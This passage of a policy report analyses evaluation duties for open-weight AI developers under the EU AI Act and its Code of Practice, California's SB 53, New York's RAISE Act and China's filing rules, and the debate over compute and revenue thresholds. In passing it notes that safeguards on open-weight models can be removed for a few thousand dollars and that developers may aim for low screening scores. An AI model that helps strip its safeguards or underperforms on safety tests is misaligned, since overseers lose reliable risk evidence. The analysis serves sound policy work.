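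Antitrust law is another risk. Sharing information about a security flaw is usually legally safer for competitors than agreeing to delay their products, and a shared limit on which models to release could look like such an agreement. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum says its own system complies with antitrust rules, so lawful sharing seems possible, at least for companies with good lawyers, but a ten-person team may not be able to afford the legal advice.

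The least familiar objection to pooled testing is that all developers would share the same mistakes. If they all rely on one virology test and it misses an important skill, none of them will notice. A pool should probably pay for at least two independent methods, like the different hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on GLM-5.2.

Most of these objections are weaker for models that are already public. An industry body could pay to study modified open-weight models, work that no small company has much reason to fund alone. No company would have to reveal a secret or agree to delay a release. The AI Safety Fund may be too small to support this work for long, since the Forum has already allocated more than $10 million from what it calls a $12 million initiative. Attackers could also use the detailed findings to choose which model to download. The Forum's guidance would therefore restrict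 those findings to trusted networks, and smaller developers would have to be admitted to one to see them.

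## Which laws and codes require an assessment

A developer can ignore evaluators, institutes and industry bodies unless a law makes it assess its model. The European Union's law is the most likely to apply to a smaller developer. California and New York place their main duties on companies with large revenues, and China's pre-release filing mostly covers the content of a chatbot's answers.

### The EU's computing threshold

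The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). Under the Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

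Open release exempts developers only from lighter duties. A developer below the threshold that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. The distinction makes sense because open release can partly replace documentation by letting people inspect the model, but it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker, and it makes misuse harder to stop.

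A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they place a systemic-risk model on the market, even if they release the weights for free.

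The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the amendment replaces only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU. It does not change the threshold, the open-source exemption or the duties above the threshold.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

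### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code, not from the Act. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't follow the code must convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess in a systemic-risk model, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and large-scale hacking. Developers must try as hard as likely attackers would to draw out the model's abilities, and must test its safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning. This assessment is closer to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss than to Reflection's tests of Beam.

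The evaluation team must know the field, for example through a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15, and Reflection and Moonshot each left even less time between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

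A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger. This is the argument from comparison again, but with more protection against a series of small increases, because a reference model released since the Code must have had its own full assessment. A model that used the exception to skip part of its assessment therefore shouldn't be able to serve as the next reference.

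Older models can qualify as safe references more easily. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be one, even if nobody assessed it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, so it might qualify. This loophole is becoming less useful as new models outscore those of mid-2025.

The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must justify the exception in its report to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

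This exception waives the outside evaluation, but the company's own evaluation team still needs knowledge of the field. A company that has no specialists, such as biologists, and can find none to hire could run every public benchmark and still fall short of the Code.

Small firms must still do the assessment, but they can give less detail in their reports and make one board member, rather than a committee, responsible for oversight. They can also ask the AI Office for help finding or working with evaluators. The Office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to. Its contract with SecureBio and partners could give it specialists to call on.

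The July amendment defined these firms in the Act by reference to existing EU recommendations. A small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. For a "small mid-cap", the limits are 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Reflection has an estimated headcount just under 250. If its turnover is still within the limit and no large company owns a quarter or more of it, it could count as a small or medium-sized firm despite the billions it has raised.

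### Which open-weight developers have signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026. Smaller companies on the list that have released open weights include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, LINAGORA and Pleias. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Reflection and Ai2 were not on the list.

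Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a company has assessed its models' risks. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and several of the smaller signatories have probably never trained one. Companies also had a practical reason to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

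Outsiders may not see the results of assessments done under the Code. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, but must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral had signed the Code when the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for risk assessment. Mistral may have given the AI Office information that the institute never saw, or its models may have fallen outside the Code's safety chapter.

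### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

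A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, it must summarise the assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that none were. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish basic facts about their models and report serious safety incidents, but they don't have to publish a risk assessment.

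SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. For hacking, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that only helps a human attacker may not count. The EU Code is broader because it includes models that significantly lower the barriers for people who want to carry out large attacks.

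New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days. The bill the legislature first passed had a threshold for spending on computing instead of revenue. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, known as distilled models, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

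A company preparing for both European and Californian rules can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53.

No federal rule appears to require an assessment. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary evaluation process, and its section on that process does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the Californian and New York statutes may still face lawsuits.

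### Who falls above and below the lines

Outsiders can roughly estimate a language model's training computation by multiplying its active parameters (those it uses for each token) by the number of training tokens, then by six. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, or two thirds of the EU threshold.

EconoTimes reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. At that size, K3 would cross the EU threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens, and California's if trained on about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above the EU threshold and below California's.

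Beam has 501 billion parameters in total. If it activates the same share of them as K3, it would need about 90 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, so it could easily be below the threshold. If it activates a larger share, it would need fewer tokens. All the entries in this table are estimates.

| Developer and model | EU line, 10^25 operations | California and New York line, 10^26 operations | Revenue line, $500 million |
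|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Probably below | Below | Probably below |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Probably above | Probably below | Probably below |
| Reflection, Beam | Uncertain | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Probably above | Uncertain | Far above |

On these estimates, none of the three smaller developers has to publish a risk assessment in California or New York. The EU's rules probably cover Moonshot but may not cover Z.ai. CAISI judged that Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. If GLM-5.2 builds on the same base as GLM-5, further training would have to increase the total computation by nearly half to cross the EU threshold.

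### What China's filing tests

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require many companies to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before offering a chatbot to the public. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including politically forbidden content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.

The company tests its service on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. These tests could include a question about weapons, but the result would show only whether the service refused, not what the model can do.

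*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly concludes that the 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. China's national AI safety framework of September 2025 mentions the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and not a condition of filing.

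The filing therefore isn't evidence that Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek has assessed biological or hacking capability. It also applies to services offered to the public in China, not to weights that people download abroad.

### Voluntary pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025, and a few more joined later. Of the signatories that release open weights, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere had published one by about the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, its Chinese name, had not. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues could find only a Mistral framework for moderating users' inputs, which included no capability testing. Z.ai's paper with Concordia AI followed in 2026.

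The companies that missed the deadline were mostly smaller ones, which may have lacked the staff, though Cohere is also small and met it. Writing a framework also takes much less work than carrying out an assessment, so even the companies that kept their promise to write one may have done little testing.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves companies wide discretion to skip it. Six countries and ten companies signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Call adds little for Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, four signatories that had already signed the EU Code. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Reflection.

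### The dispute over thresholds

Supporters of computing and revenue thresholds want to spare companies and researchers who could not afford a full assessment. Three specialists working for the Code's 20 business days, at the $500 an hour assumed earlier for SecureBio's experts, would cost $240,000. Reflection could easily afford that, but the expense could stop a university group from releasing a model.

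A computing threshold is also easy to apply. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use and can plan for an assessment, but it can't be sure how good the model will be at virology until the model exists.

On 24 July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google published a letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. EconoTimes reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies adapt models cheaply and keep control of their data, but acknowledge that developers may have little oversight of a model after its release. These benefits are real, even though some signatories would profit from open weights.

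Critics reply that a model trained with relatively little computation can be dangerous. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet in 2025 OpenAI chose R1-0528 as one of the strongest open-weight models to compare with gpt-oss. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer can get some of the benefit of another company's training without counting the computation it took.

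A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. If better methods halve each year the computation needed for a given ability, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about three years and four months.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee gave a more recent example in a joint report in November 2026. An American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, according to the report. The committees have a reason to emphasise the danger because they want American alternatives to Chinese models, but CAISI and UK AISI had also found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was good at hacking.

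Revenue is an even worse guide to danger because it doesn't measure what a model can do. It also doesn't show whether the developer can pay for an assessment. Reflection has billions of dollars in funding but probably falls below the $500 million revenue threshold. A threshold based on money raised, or on computing spending as in New York's first bill, would better measure what a company can afford.

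The EU's computation threshold can miss capable models. The Commission can partly correct this by designating such a model, which creates a duty to assess it. For open-weight models, this may come too late, because the Commission would often learn how capable a model was only after its release, when requiring an assessment could no longer keep the weights private.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that how open each release is should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Government institutes would develop risk thresholds and publish testing methods, and a developer could release the weights only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. The researchers want interim standards because formal international ones take too long. They also warn that the EU could end up examining closed models strictly while equally capable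 open ones are released with little oversight.

This rule addresses the main fault of compute thresholds, because a small but dangerous model would face the same test as a large one. It also creates a heavy burden of proof. Attackers can remove the refusals from current open-weight models, so the developer of a highly capable model might never manage to show that its risks are under control. The rule could therefore effectively ban open release of the strongest models. If only Europe adopted it, Mistral would have to hold models back even though Europeans could still download Chinese ones.

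The tiered approach also needs someone to do the testing, which smaller developers would struggle most to arrange. A cheaper version would first screen models from developers of any size with public hacking and biology benchmarks, and require a specialist only when a model scored above a set level. A company with a few engineers could run the screen in days. The company would have to test a version of its model that didn't refuse requests, and regulators would need to check some results themselves, since developers would have a reason to aim for a low score.
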